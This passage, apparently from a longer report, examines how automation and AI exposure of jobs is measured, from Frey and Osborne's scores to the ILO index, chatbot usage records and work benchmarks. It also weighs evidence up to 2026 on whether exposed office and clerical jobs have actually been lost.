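A cut-off also loses information. Aircraft mechanics, at 0.71, count in full towards the 47 percent, but maids, at 0.69, are left out. A score of 0.7 leaves a 30 percent chance that the occupation can't be automated, yet every job in it goes into the total. Using an average score can also mislead. The 100 bookkeepers in the example have a mean score of 64 percent, so a researcher who gave each of them that score would count none of them as at risk.

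### What the scores leave out

None of the three studies estimates when a job will disappear. Frey and Osborne wrote that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." But they also suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline. They expected a first wave of automation to replace most transport, production and office support workers, followed by a slowdown while engineers worked on the bottlenecks. It isn't surprising that many readers took the 47 percent as a forecast. The OECD (2018) encouraged a similar reading when it summarised the 14 percent as one in seven jobs that "may be lost".

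Frey and Osborne's estimate also leaves out cost, because they asked only whether a machine could do the work, not whether it would do it more cheaply than a person. A small firm that pays one bookkeeper $50,000 a year has no reason to install a system that costs $80,000 a year to run, even if the system does everything the bookkeeper does. If many bookkeepers lost their jobs, their wages would probably fall, which would make the system harder to justify.

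Arntz and colleagues collected evidence that firms are slow to adopt technology that is already on sale. In a 2015 German survey, only 18 percent of firms were familiar with Industrie 4.0, the government's programme for connecting factories digitally, and 4 percent had started such a project or were about to. German firms seem to have adopted computer-controlled cutting machines widely only after the technology became part of apprentices' training. Legal questions, such as who is liable when a driverless car crashes, can also delay adoption.

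The scores cover a fixed list of jobs, but work changes over time. When computers spread through offices in earlier decades, most of the adjustment happened within occupations, as workers dropped some tasks and took on others. Frey and Osborne acknowledged that they did not capture automation that only frees workers to do other tasks. They also left out the jobs that new technology creates and any extra demand that results when it makes a product cheaper.

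A later OECD paper that Quintini co-wrote, *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate*, counts skills instead of jobs. It finds that only 18 to 27 percent of the skills and abilities required in the riskiest occupations are highly automatable. On that basis, these occupations will be reorganised more often than they disappear, and many of the people in them will need retraining. A score of 0.98 is the model's probability that machines could do the whole job. Reading it as the proportion of the job a machine can do makes it hard to reconcile with the OECD result.

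### How the scores have held up

The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), a report from the bodies that advise the US government on science, checked the 47 percent estimate against employment in accounting-type work. It reports that Frey and Osborne had put the risk of automation at 97 percent or above for accounting, bookkeeping, payroll and tax preparation, but employment in these occupations then grew by 19 percent in seven years. Employment had doubled since 1990, from 0.6 million to 1.2 million workers, even though software for all four kinds of work had been spreading.

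This is good evidence against a rapid collapse, but weaker evidence about bookkeepers than it looks. Frey and Osborne's list has accountants and auditors at 0.94, not 0.97. More importantly, the 1.2 million seems to be the number of people employed by firms that sell accounting services, whatever their jobs. It cannot be the total for the four occupations, because the United States has about 1.5 million bookkeeping clerks alone. If an insurer closed its bookkeeping department and hired an outside firm, the 1.2 million would rise while the number of bookkeepers fell. Still, about 1.5 million people work as bookkeeping clerks more than a decade after Frey and Osborne gave the occupation a score of 0.98.

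The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) compared Nedelkoska and Quintini's risk scores with employment growth in 21 countries between 2012 and 2019. Employment rose in nearly every country, and it grew no more slowly in countries with more jobs at risk. Across occupations, however, it grew by an average of 6 percent in the riskier half and 18 percent in the safer half. The OECD called its risk estimates "good predictors" of employment growth.

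The risk estimates predicted employment growth less well for particular occupations. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk, with half of their jobs above the cut-off, yet their employment grew faster than that of any other group except computing professionals. Among office workers, employment in a mixed group that the OECD calls "other clerical support workers" shrank by 13.5 percent, the largest fall of any occupation, while employment of general and keyboard clerks grew slightly more than the 12 percent average.

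Those averages also give small and large occupations equal weight, and the period began when many countries were still recovering from the financial crisis. The test doesn't prove that automation caused the slower growth in the riskier half, since trade and changes in what people buy also affect which occupations expand. But it does support the ranking. Jobs with high scores tended to do worse than jobs with low scores, usually by growing more slowly rather than shrinking.

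Quintini's slides similarly describe fears of mass technological unemployment as probably exaggerated, but predict that many jobs will change significantly. They also note that the scores may be too high at the low end, which apparently means low-skilled jobs. This matters because all three studies found that risk falls as education and pay rise. In 2012, 74 percent of workers with little education were in the riskier half of occupations, compared with 13 percent of highly educated workers.

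Those averages were reassuring for graduates in general, but less so for those in replacement-level jobs, because bookkeeping, claims and clerical work had some of the highest scores on Frey and Osborne's list. The list's low scores for some graduate occupations have also held up badly. Writers and authors and application software developers scored 0.04, and graphic designers 0.08, because Frey and Osborne expected the need for creative and social intelligence to limit automation for decades. Language models now write both prose and software. In 2013, the list ranked writing and programming applications among the safest fifth of occupations, and cooking in a restaurant, at 0.96, among the riskiest tenth.

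## How exposure to AI is measured

Frey and Osborne asked whether machines could take over a whole occupation. Researchers who study language models usually estimate how much of each task the technology could do, then combine the estimates for each occupation. Since 2023 they have built such measures from raters' judgements, records of chatbot use, and tests in which AI systems attempt real work. The measures consistently rate much clerical work as highly exposed, but their results differ for many other office jobs.

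### Rating tasks against a chatbot

In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) wrote the rubric that several later measures reuse. Three of the four worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The team took 19,265 task descriptions from O\*NET, the database Frey and Osborne had used, and imagined an average worker doing each task with a laptop and OpenAI's most powerful model.

A task is E1, or directly exposed, if the chatbot alone would at least halve the time it takes at equal quality. Equal quality means that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. Translating a letter or summarising a medium-length document is E1. A task is E2 if the chatbot alone would not save that much time but software built around it could, such as a program that suggests replies to a customer service agent during a conversation. All other tasks, including those that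 need a lot of human contact, are E0, or not exposed.

The raters' instructions defined E2 broadly. Contract negotiation counted as E2 because each side could write down its position and have a model settle the dispute, although many people would first have to accept this way of negotiating.

The labels are used to calculate three scores for each occupation. Alpha (α) is the share of tasks labeled E1, beta (β) is alpha plus half the share labeled E2, and zeta (ζ) is alpha plus the whole E2 share. For example, an occupation with 20 equally important tasks, of which 8 are E1, 6 are E2 and 6 are E0, has an alpha of 0.40, a beta of 0.55 and a zeta of 0.70.

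α = 8 / 20 = 0.40

β = (8 + 0.5 × 6) / 20 = 0.55

ζ = (8 + 6) / 20 = 0.70

The half weight in β allows for the cost and effort of building the extra software. For some results, Eloundou and colleagues also gave O\*NET's core tasks double weight. If 12 of the 20 tasks were core, including all six E0 tasks, ζ would fall from 0.70 to about 0.63.

The best-known results, from 2023, use β. About 80 percent of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent in occupations with at least half exposed. These totals depend heavily on software that mostly did not exist at the time. The share of workers with more than half of their tasks exposed was 3 percent with the chatbot alone and up to 49 percent with all the software that the raters could imagine. The later version of *GPTs are GPTs*, in *Science*, gives these two shares as 1.8 percent and just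 over 46 percent of jobs.

Writers, interpreters and survey researchers had β scores above 0.8, among the highest. Dishwashers and stonemasons were among 34 occupations with no exposed tasks. Occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree averaged 0.47, those that require some college but no degree averaged 0.39, and those that require only a high school diploma averaged 0.20. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists bookkeeping clerks in the middle group.

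The raters had already reviewed the output of OpenAI's models, so they knew the technology better than they knew most of the occupations. GPT-4, the company's newest model at the time, also labelled the tasks. It agreed with the people on 81 percent of tasks about whether the chatbot alone was enough, a label called E1. But people labelled about 15 percent of tasks E1 and GPT-4 about 14 percent, so random labelling at those rates would have produced 75 percent agreement. The correlation between the two sets of labels was only 0.22, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The correlation was 0.65 on whether a task was exposed at all, with or without extra software.

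The rubric's assumptions are out of date. Raters had to assume that the chatbot could handle only about 2,000 words of context, knew nothing from the past year unless the user supplied it, and could not work with images. Reading longer documents, finding current facts on the internet and interpreting scanned pages therefore counted as E2, but ordinary chatbots can now do all three. If the six E2 tasks in the example became E1, α would rise from 0.40 to 0.70, while ζ would stay the same. Eloundou and colleagues meant ζ as an upper bound, but it reflects what raters could imagine in 2023, and AI agents may now be able to do some of the tasks labelled E0.

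### The International Labour Organization's index

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, instead estimated how much of a task generative AI could automate. Its scale runs from 0, meaning none of the task, to 1, meaning all of it without a person. A task that a model speeds up but cannot finish would be fully exposed under the Eloundou rubric, but might score around 0.5 on the ILO scale.

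For *Generative AI and Jobs*, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) sampled 2,861 of the 29,753 tasks in Poland's official list of occupations and asked 1,640 employed people in Poland to rate tasks from their own broad occupational group on a slider. Experts then scored a smaller sample. Language models reconciled the two sets of scores and filled in the tasks the experts had not covered. A model given these scores as examples then predicted scores for every task in the international classification of occupations, and the researchers settled large changes from their 2023 edition by hand.

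This procedure gives each occupation an average score and a standard deviation, which shows how much the scores vary between its tasks. The top band, Gradient 4, contains occupations whose average is at least 0.6 and stays at or above 0.5 after subtracting the standard deviation, so nearly all their tasks score high. Only 13 occupations qualify. Most are clerical, including data entry clerks (0.70), bookkeeping clerks (0.64) and payroll clerks (0.61), but financial analysts (0.62) also qualify. Accountants (0.51) are one band lower, and lawyers (0.36) count as only minimally exposed.

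The six office occupations described earlier look quite different on this index than on Frey and Osborne's list. The ILO classification does not match the American one exactly, so the table uses the nearest group for each occupation.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Nearest ILO group | ILO index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping clerks | 0.98 | Accounting and bookkeeping clerks | 0.64 |
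| Claims adjusters | 0.98 | Valuers and loss assessors | 0.45 |
| Secretaries | 0.96 | Secretaries (general) | 0.58 |
| Paralegals | 0.94 | Legal and related associate professionals | 0.39 |
| Customer service representatives | 0.55 | Contact centre information clerks | 0.58 |
| Human resources specialists | 0.31 | Personnel and careers professionals | 0.45 |

The two columns use different scales, one a probability for the whole job and the other an average across tasks, so only the rankings can be compared. Bookkeeping is at or near the top of both. Paralegals fall from the high-risk group in the first column to last place in the second, while customer service moves up to rank alongside secretaries. Claims work has a middling average because its tasks differ widely. The standard deviation of its task scores is 0.19, compared with 0.07 for bookkeeping, which fits a job that combines writing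 reports with inspecting damaged houses.

Average exposure scores for clerical jobs fell between 2023 and 2025, even though the technology improved. In 2023, GPT-4 scored the tasks with little human input and gave some, such as taking meeting notes and scheduling appointments, up to 0.9. Two years of use showed that people still had to do much of that work. Scores for web developers and financial analysts rose over the same period, as models learned to handle images and carry out multi-step tasks. Changes in such an index therefore partly reflect changes in opinion about what the tools can already do.

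The index also gives every task the same weight, because neither classification records how much time workers spend on each task. If a bookkeeping clerk spends four days a week on invoices and an hour on phone calls, the index counts the two tasks equally.

### Counting what people do with AI

Other researchers measure how people already use AI instead of rating what it could do. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, sorts conversations with its models by the O\*NET task they resemble. It separates automated use, in which the person hands the task over, from augmentative use, in which the person and the model work on it together. Meng and Chen (2026) explain in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* that the company's score counts automated tasks in full and augmented tasks as half. Tasks count as zero if the 2023 rubric judged them infeasible or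 if they have no work-related use.

Suppose people use Claude to automate 4 of the 20 tasks in the earlier example and get help from it with 6 more. If the tasks take equal time, the observed score is (4 + 3) / 20, or 0.35, compared with a ζ of 0.70. In Anthropic's 2026 ranking, computer programmers came first and customer service representatives second, and data entry keyers were also near the top.

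Microsoft researchers took a similar approach in *Working with AI* (2025), using 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot. They recorded both what the user was trying to do and what the chatbot did, which often differed. When someone asks for help fixing a printer, for example, the user is doing a repair and the chatbot is giving technical advice. The highest-scoring fields included computing, office and administrative support, and sales, and the highest-scoring occupations included interpreters and writers.

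Measures of use and exposure can rank the same job differently. Brookings, a US think tank, notes that several clerical and administrative occupations rank low on use but high on exposure. Offices may have been slow to adopt the tools, or raters may have overestimated what the tools can do. The usage records may also be incomplete. If an insurer processes claims with a system built on another company's model, neither Anthropic nor Microsoft will have a record of that use.

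According to survey figures that Meng and Chen cite, employed Americans aged 18 to 64 spent only 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their work hours using generative AI from late 2024 to mid-2026, and workers report saving 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours with it. The observed-use scores do not measure hours, so an occupation can score high because people use AI for many of its tasks, even if they use it only briefly for each.

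Governments and newspapers also follow AI through activity indices, which usually report a ratio. The best known in labour statistics is the OECD.AI hiring index, the growth in hiring of people with AI skills minus the growth in all hiring. Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, object that a ratio hides which of its parts changed. If AI hiring grows by 12 percent and all hiring by 5 percent, the index is about 7. It is also about 7 if AI hiring grows by 2 percent while all hiring falls by 5 percent. The publisher does not release the counts that would distinguish the boom in the first case from the slump in the second.

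The flaw matters most when someone uses the index to test whether AI is replacing workers, since total hiring affects both the index and employment. Bertamini and colleagues prove that a regression of employment growth on the index can give a positive or negative result when AI has no effect, and can give zero when it has one. Adding more years of data does not fix this. In data for 24 European countries, a higher index was associated with employment growth about 0.5 percentage points lower, but most of the signal came from two or three countries. The smallest effect the data could reliably detect was 1.8 to 4.5 times as large as the one they found. Publishing the underlying counts would remove part of the problem, but some other shock could still have moved AI hiring and employment together.

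This criticism is a reason to distrust a chart in which "AI activity" rises as office employment falls. It does not apply directly to task scores such as the ILO's, which are not ratios of two changing counts.

### Setting AI to do paid work

A more direct method is to give AI systems real work tasks and have people judge the results. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) collected tasks from experienced professionals in 44 occupations, including accountants, lawyers, financial analysts, customer service representatives and medical secretaries. Each task comes with instructions and often reference files, and the result is an ordinary work product such as a spreadsheet, a legal brief or a slide deck. Other professionals from the same occupation then compare the model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which.

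The best model in the first round matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons. By March 2026, OpenAI reported 83 percent for GPT-5.4, and companies have released stronger models since.

The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, produced a much lower figure. It tested AI agents on complete freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as architecture, video production, product design and data analysis, and counted a project as a success if a reasonable client would accept the result. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. That figure is too old to describe current agents, but it is still useful to compare with the GDPval result from about the same time. GDPval tasks are well defined and come with the relevant files, while a freelance project can require many kinds of file,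 several rounds of checking and a finished product with nothing missing.

Mid-skill office work includes both kinds of task. Reconciling last month's accounts from tidy files resembles a GDPval task, while finding out why a supplier has billed twice may involve three departments and a phone call. Neither test covers enough clerical occupations to rank them against analytical and professional ones, so the tests are better evidence about particular kinds of work than about whole jobs.

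### How far the measures disagree

One way to compare measures is by whether they give higher scores to better-paid jobs. The ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) reports the correlation between exposure scores and pay for several measures. Besides those described above, it covers one by Felten and colleagues, who matched progress in AI applications to the abilities each occupation needs, and one by Webb, who compared the wording of AI patents with that of task descriptions.

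| Measure | What it scores | Correlation with pay |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Whole occupations, from expert labels | −0.56 |
| Webb | Overlap between patents and tasks | 0.27 |
| ILO index, 2023 edition | Tasks, rated by GPT-4 | 0.28 |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Tasks, by time saved | 0.42 |
| Felten and colleagues | Abilities that AI also has | 0.54 |

The older measure's correlation has the opposite sign from those of the others, so a study using it will find that low-paid workers are the most threatened, while a study using any of the newer measures will tend to find the reverse. The newer measures also differ from one another, since a correlation of 0.28 is weak and one of 0.54 is fairly strong.

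The same occupation can score very differently on different measures. Writers and authors scored 0.04 on Frey and Osborne's 2013 list, about 0.83 on the human-rated β, and 0.55 on the ILO index. Accountants scored 0.94 on the 2013 list and 0.51 on the ILO index, while GPT-4 rated all their tasks as exposed once software existed to help. The scores differ partly because the measures define exposure differently, and probably also because the ratings are noisy, since people and GPT-4 often disagreed even when they used nearly the same rubric.

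Eloundou and colleagues checked how well average pay and earlier exposure measures could jointly predict their own scores. Together these explained between 60 and 73 percent of the variation between occupations, leaving more than a quarter specific to the new scores. The choice of measure can therefore change which workers a researcher counts as exposed when comparing employment in exposed and unexposed jobs.

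The measures agree most on clerical work with standard documents. Bookkeeping scores high on Frey and Osborne's list and on the ILO index, and data entry scores high on the ILO index and in Anthropic's records of use. The measures differ most on paralegals, claims adjusters and accountants, whose jobs mix paperwork with judgement, inspection or dealing with clients.

### Why scores now rise with pay and education

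Language models work mainly with text and code, and better-paid jobs involve more of both. Eloundou and colleagues compared their exposure scores with O\*NET's ratings of how important each skill is to an occupation. With other basic skills held constant, moving from the lowest to the highest importance raised β by about 0.47 for writing and 0.62 for programming, and lowered it by about 0.23 for science and 0.20 for critical thinking. Manual work scored close to zero, and many of the lowest-paid jobs are manual.

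Frey and Osborne's automation scores were lower for better-paid occupations because professional work relied more on skills they treated as bottlenecks to automation. Language models can draft persuasive letters, so those bottlenecks now protect professional work much less, at least for the writing.

In the human β ratings, exposure drops slightly at the top, from an average of 0.47 for jobs that need two to four years of preparation to 0.43 for those that need more, such as law and pharmacy. The ILO index rates clerks as more exposed than most professionals, so exposure is less closely related to pay in that index. Clerical work also leaves women more exposed than men. In high-income countries, 9.6 percent of employed women work in Gradient 4 occupations, compared with 3.5 percent of employed men.

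The change affects both the jobs graduates hoped for and their fallback jobs. On the 2013 list, office workers could often reduce their risk by moving up into work that needed more creativity or more contact with people. On the ILO index, a bookkeeping clerk who retrains as a financial analyst only lowers their exposure score from 0.64 to 0.62.

### Helping a worker and replacing one

An exposure score usually cannot show whether AI would help a worker or do the job instead. The Eloundou rubric classifies a task as exposed based only on whether AI would cut the time it takes by at least half. A clerk's task of copying claim forms into a database therefore counts the same if a model does all of it as a lawyer's task of writing a contract if a model's draft reduces the work from three hours to one hour of corrections. Prescribing medication is labeled E2, although the rubric includes a note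 that a person would still have to make the final decision.

Researchers have tried to separate the two effects. The ILO's 2023 edition sorted occupations into those with potential for "automation" and those with potential for "augmentation", but it put 16.2 percent of world employment in a category called "the big unknown". The 2025 edition replaced these labels with the four gradients. Anthropic's score counts augmentative use at half weight, so an occupation in which people get AI's help with ten tasks has the same score as one in which they hand five over to it.

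None of these solutions shows whether an employer will need fewer clerks. A task can also disappear without any machine doing it. The ILO gives the example of typewriter repair, which vanished when offices switched to computers. An exposure measure based on the tasks of 1980 would have rated typewriter mechanics as safe.

### What a percentage of exposed jobs means

UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025) summarises the ILO index in its headline, but the article explains that AI is more likely to change jobs than to cause widespread losses. The one-in-four figure is also broader than it sounds because it combines all four gradients of exposure. Only 3.3 percent of world employment is in Gradient 4, where most tasks score high.

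An occupation enters the lowest gradient if its average score plus the standard deviation across its tasks reaches 0.5, so one with a low average can qualify if its tasks vary enough. Drivers of cars, taxis and vans average 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.23, for a total of 0.51, so they are among the one in four. Telecommunications technicians have a higher average of 0.45, but their standard deviation is 0.04, so they total 0.49 and are not included.

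The threshold matters just as much in the American figures. From the same set of human ratings, Eloundou and colleagues could report that 3, 19, 49 or 80 percent of workers were exposed. The first three figures rest on different assumptions about software, but all use a cut-off of about half of an occupation's tasks. The 80 percent figure lowers the cut-off to a tenth. To interpret any of these percentages, a reader needs to know which technology the raters had in mind, how much of a task it had to affect, and what share of such tasks made a job count as exposed.

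A claim that a certain share of workers is exposed to AI means that they work in occupations where, according to raters or a model, AI could speed up or do enough of the listed tasks. This is a judgement about technical potential and, like Frey and Osborne's scores, it leaves out timing, cost and demand. The ILO recommends treating exposure scores as early warnings that a job's tasks are likely to change, and checking them against data on actual employment and pay.

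The percentage is not a share of working time either. In the earlier example of an occupation with 20 tasks and a ζ of 0.70, the 14 exposed tasks might be short ones, such as routine letters, that together fill 12 hours of a 40-hour week. Halving the time they take would free six hours, or 15 percent of the week, but only once the employer had bought the software and the clerk was using it for all 14 tasks.

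## Why an exposed job may survive

A clerk may keep their job even if software can do six hours of their weekly work. Before cutting the job, the employer has to buy the software, find that the software and the checking of its output cost less than the clerk's time, and reorganize the work so that the saved hours add up to whole jobs. Even then, the job may survive if customers want more of the cheaper service or if the remaining tasks are worth paying for.

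### From an exposed task to a dismissal

Most firms have not gone far in adopting AI. A European Central Bank study of about 6,000 firms found that around 70 percent of euro-area firms used AI to some extent in 2025, but only 7 percent described their use as significant (Cyprus Mail, *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress*, 2026). In the United States, 24 percent of businesses with employees used AI in October 2026, up from 17 percent eleven months earlier, according to Census Bureau figures. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) compares these figures with the slower spread of the personal computer.

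People also use language models for fewer tasks than the models could help with. On the 2023 rubric of Eloundou and colleagues, language models could speed up 94 percent of the tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, but Anthropic estimated in March 2026 that people were using Claude for 33 percent. The company attributes such gaps to the models' limits, legal restrictions, missing software and the need for a person to check the result. For example, a model could help a doctor's office authorise prescription refills, but Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude for this.

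Checking also affects the cost. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a task takes a person one hour at a wage of w. A machine can do it for a cost of m, counting failed attempts, but a person then spends v hours reviewing and correcting the result. The machine saves money only if

m < w(1 − v)

If a task takes an hour for a clerk who costs $30 an hour, and reviewing the machine's work takes 15 minutes, the machine saves money only if it costs less than $22.50 per task. If the review takes 50 minutes, the limit drops to $5. A data entry is quick to check against the form, but checking a summary of a disputed claim may mean rereading the file. The firm also has to recover the cost of installing the system.

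For automation to eliminate a job, the time it saves also has to add up to one. Workers in the euro area who use AI report saving a median of three hours a week, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026). In an office of ten clerks, that would be 30 hours a week, less than one full-time post, and the manager would have to combine small amounts of time from all ten.

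So far, few employers seem to have cut posts in this way. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that only 5 percent of firms in the Census Bureau's survey reported any effect of AI on employment, and as many reported gains as losses. The review also describes a large Danish study in which AI changed how people spent their time at work but not their employment, hours or earnings. Human resources executives say they see the effects mostly in merged roles and in vacancies they decide not to fill.

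### When a cheaper service sells more

Suppose a bookkeeping firm prepares monthly accounts for small businesses. Each set takes ten hours at $40 an hour, labour is the firm's only cost, and competition keeps the price at cost, so a set sells for $400. Software then cuts the labour needed for each set by a share a. If a = 0.4, a set takes six hours and the price falls to $240.

How many more sets the firm sells depends on ε (epsilon), the responsiveness of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If ε stays the same at every price, sales change by a factor of (1 − a)^(−ε). Each set needs only (1 − a) as much labour as before, so the new employment ratio is

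(1 − a) × (1 − a)^(−ε) = (1 − a)^(1 − ε)

Before the software, let the firm sell 1,000 sets and use 10,000 hours of work.

| Responsiveness of demand (ε) | Sets sold afterwards | Hours of work afterwards | Employment ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,291 | 7,746 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 1,667 | 10,000 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 2,152 | 12,910 | 1.29 |

Since wages are the only cost, employment rises and falls with customers' total spending. If a 40 percent price cut leads customers to spend more on accounts than before, the firm needs more bookkeepers, even though each set of accounts takes less work.

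Real offices depart from these assumptions, usually in ways that leave fewer jobs. If the firm keeps half of the saving as profit, the price falls by only 20 percent, and employment at ε = 1.5 drops to 0.84 times its original level instead of rising to 1.29 times. The result is the same if the firm passes on the whole saving but wages are only half of its costs.

This matters for mid-skill knowledge work because most office workers produce something their employer does not sell separately. An insurer's customers buy policies, not claims processing. If claims handling makes up 10 percent of the premium, a 40 percent saving in that labour cuts the premium by 4 percent. Even with ε at 1.5, the insurer sells only about 6 percent more policies, and employment in claims falls to 0.64 of its previous level. A company might respond to cheaper reports and analysis by asking its staff for more of them,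 which could protect some analysts, but the number of claims limits how much claims processing an insurer needs.

Demand can also level off. Once every small business in town has its accounts done monthly, a further price cut brings in few new orders, so ε falls as the price does. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, gives the example of four cashiers replaced by four self-checkout kiosks and one attendant. The kiosks don't lead shoppers to buy more groceries.

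The formula also assumes that a person does part of every extra unit, which stops being true when a machine takes over the whole job. With ε at 1.5 and 90 percent of the labour saved, the formula predicts that employment triples. If the machine can then also do the last 10 percent, employment falls to zero. Tawil's other example, the hand-weavers of the early nineteenth century, shows how this can happen. Their pay and numbers fell sharply after mechanised looms spread, because mills could meet the demand for cloth without them.

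### Which tasks the machine takes

The formula treats all the hours in a job alike. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, argue that the effect on workers depends on whether automation removes the expert tasks or the inexpert ones. They compare two clerical occupations that looked equally likely to disappear forty years ago, because both followed rules that software could carry out. Since then, accounting clerks' wages have risen by 39 percent and their number has fallen by 32 percent. Inventory clerks' wages have fallen by 13 percent and their number has grown by 175 percent.

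In accounting, software took over filing and basic arithmetic, the parts that almost anyone could do. The clerks who stayed spent more time on difficult reconciliations, so fewer people qualified for the job and employers paid more for those who did. In stockrooms, scanners and inventory systems took over tracking and price calculations, which had required training. The remaining work was mostly counting and stocking shelves. Many more people could do that, and their competition for the jobs held down pay.

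Autor and Thompson tested the idea more widely by following 303 US occupations from 1980 to 2018. They judged how expert a task was by the words in its official description, on the theory that specialised tasks need rarer words. When an occupation's expertise requirement rose by one standard deviation, a large change relative to other occupations, its wages rose by 18 percent and its employment tended to shrink. Losing tasks, by contrast, lowers both pay and employment. An occupation can lose tasks and come to require more expertise at the same time, which is one reason that counting exposed tasks predicts so little about pay.

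The two clerical cases have other possible explanations. For instance, online shopping greatly increased demand for warehouse staff. But higher demand would normally have raised inventory clerks' pay along with their numbers, so the fall in their pay supports Autor and Thompson. The 39 percent rise in accounting clerks' average pay is harder to interpret, because the average can change when the mix of clerks changes. If five clerks earn $35,000 and five earn $55,000, their average pay is $45,000. If the lower-paid five leave, the average rises to $55,000 without anyone getting a raise.

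Neither outcome is good for a graduate with ordinary credentials who needs a replacement-level job. The accounting job became better but harder to get, so it helped only those who could meet the higher requirements. The inventory job became easier to get, but it also became worse.

AI can have opposite effects on two people in the same office, because a task may be expert work for one and a chore for the other. Proofreading is a chore for a professor but the main skill of an editorial assistant. In software, Autor and Thompson expect AI to raise the pay of senior engineers by relieving them of routine code, and to lower the pay of juniors, whose main contribution was writing it. They think the number of people in junior jobs might grow as the work becomes easier to enter. The early data do not fit that last prediction. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*,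 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that young workers in exposed occupations were losing ground mainly in employment, not in base pay.

People may not keep the leftover tasks either. Teams of a human and a computer briefly played better chess and Go than either could alone, until the human no longer improved the computer's play. Autor and Thompson suspect that customer service may be following the same pattern. SIEPR reports that an AI assistant raised productivity by 15 percent in one large call centre, with most of the gain among novices. If a novice can answer like an expert by using the tool, the tool can already do much of the expert's work, so an employer may eventually question whether it needs the novice.

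### Established workers in the employment data

If AI had pushed many office workers out of their jobs, unemployment should have risen faster in exposed occupations than in others. In the United States, it had not by 2026. According to SIEPR, the unemployment rate rose after 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth.

Anthropic similarly compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30 percent whose tasks hardly appear in its records of Claude use. The gap between their unemployment rates had not changed by a statistically detectable amount since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The test could detect a change of about one percentage point. That is enough to detect a doubling of the exposed group's rate from 3 to 6 percent, which Anthropic calls a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", but not a change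 of half a point.

Using data from the payroll company ADP, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread displacement. Experienced workers in exposed occupations had no employment shortfall comparable to that of young workers. Employment of experienced workers rose in jobs that rely on knowledge gained through practice and mentoring, which a model cannot easily learn from documents.

There is even some evidence of higher pay in exposed occupations. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) compared occupations that were more exposed than average with a mix of less exposed ones, weighted so that the two groups had followed the same path before ChatGPT. By August 2025, earnings in the exposed occupations were about $89 a week higher than the comparison implied, in 2010 prices, and unemployment was only 0.2 percentage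 points higher. A simpler comparison showed unemployment rising by 1.2 points, but its groups had already been diverging before ChatGPT.

The $89 probably overstates any gain to individual workers. Before weighting, weekly earnings rose by $105 in the more exposed half of occupations and about $60 in the rest, a difference of only $45. The increase was sharpest in 2024 and 2025, and in April 2024 the survey changed how it records very high earnings, which may have raised the figures for well-paid, exposed occupations. Average pay also rises when employers stop hiring junior workers, even if no one gets a raise.

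*AI and the US labour market* (Moder and Pommer, 2026), a study by two ECB economists, gives the strongest sign of lost jobs. It sorts occupations by the risk that AI would substitute for the worker. The risk index adjusts a job's exposure for how much the job complements AI, so a computer science teacher gets a lower risk than a programmer with the same exposure. Between 2019 and 2025, employment fell by more than 4 percent in high-risk occupations such as graphic design and grew by 13 percent in low-risk ones such as electrical work. Adjusted for differences between industries, employment growth was about 15 percentage points lower in high-risk occupations. Wage growth did not differ significantly.

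The gap widened faster after ChatGPT's release, which is consistent with an effect of AI, but the comparison starts in 2019, so it includes the pandemic and the first years of mass remote work. Moder and Pommer also had no data on which employers had adopted AI. Part of the 15 points may come from offshoring, changing demand or anything else that hit desk jobs harder than manual and face-to-face ones. If the gap is real, flat unemployment suggests that people moved into other occupations or that employers did not replace those who left. Moder and Pommer interpret the gap as a reallocation of jobs and say the effect on total employment is still unclear.

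According to eNCA's *AI not hitting European jobs for now*, Lebastard and Sondermann (2026) studied about 5,000 euro-area firms and found no overall difference in hiring or job cuts between those that used AI and those that did not. They also found that frequent users were 4 percent more likely than average to take on staff. This does not show that AI led to the hiring, because growing firms may also be more willing to try new tools.

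### How much displacement the null results rule out

A finding of no significant effect can mean that little happened, or that the data are too noisy to show what did. To try to tell these apart, Meng and Chen began with a benchmark. American workers save about 0.36 hours for each hour they spend using AI, so if employers cut employment by all the time saved, it would fall by 0.36 for each unit of AI time.

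They then used the government's household survey to repeat the Budget Lab at Yale's comparison of more and less exposed occupations. Between early 2022 and early 2026, employment grew about 1 percent more in the more exposed group, with a plausible range from 5 percent less to nearly 8 percent more. In the benchmark's units, the bottom of that range is a loss of 0.39, slightly larger than the benchmark of 0.36, so the data could not rule out that every hour saved had been cut from employment. In a second comparison, based on a study by Bharat Chandar, the possible loss exceeded the benchmark by more, at 0.45 against 0.35.

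The best estimate was a small gain, so these numbers reflect uncertainty rather than displacement. The range excludes a relative fall in exposed occupations much greater than 5 percent. The full-conversion benchmark is itself slightly under 5 percent, because people were using AI for only a small part of the working week.

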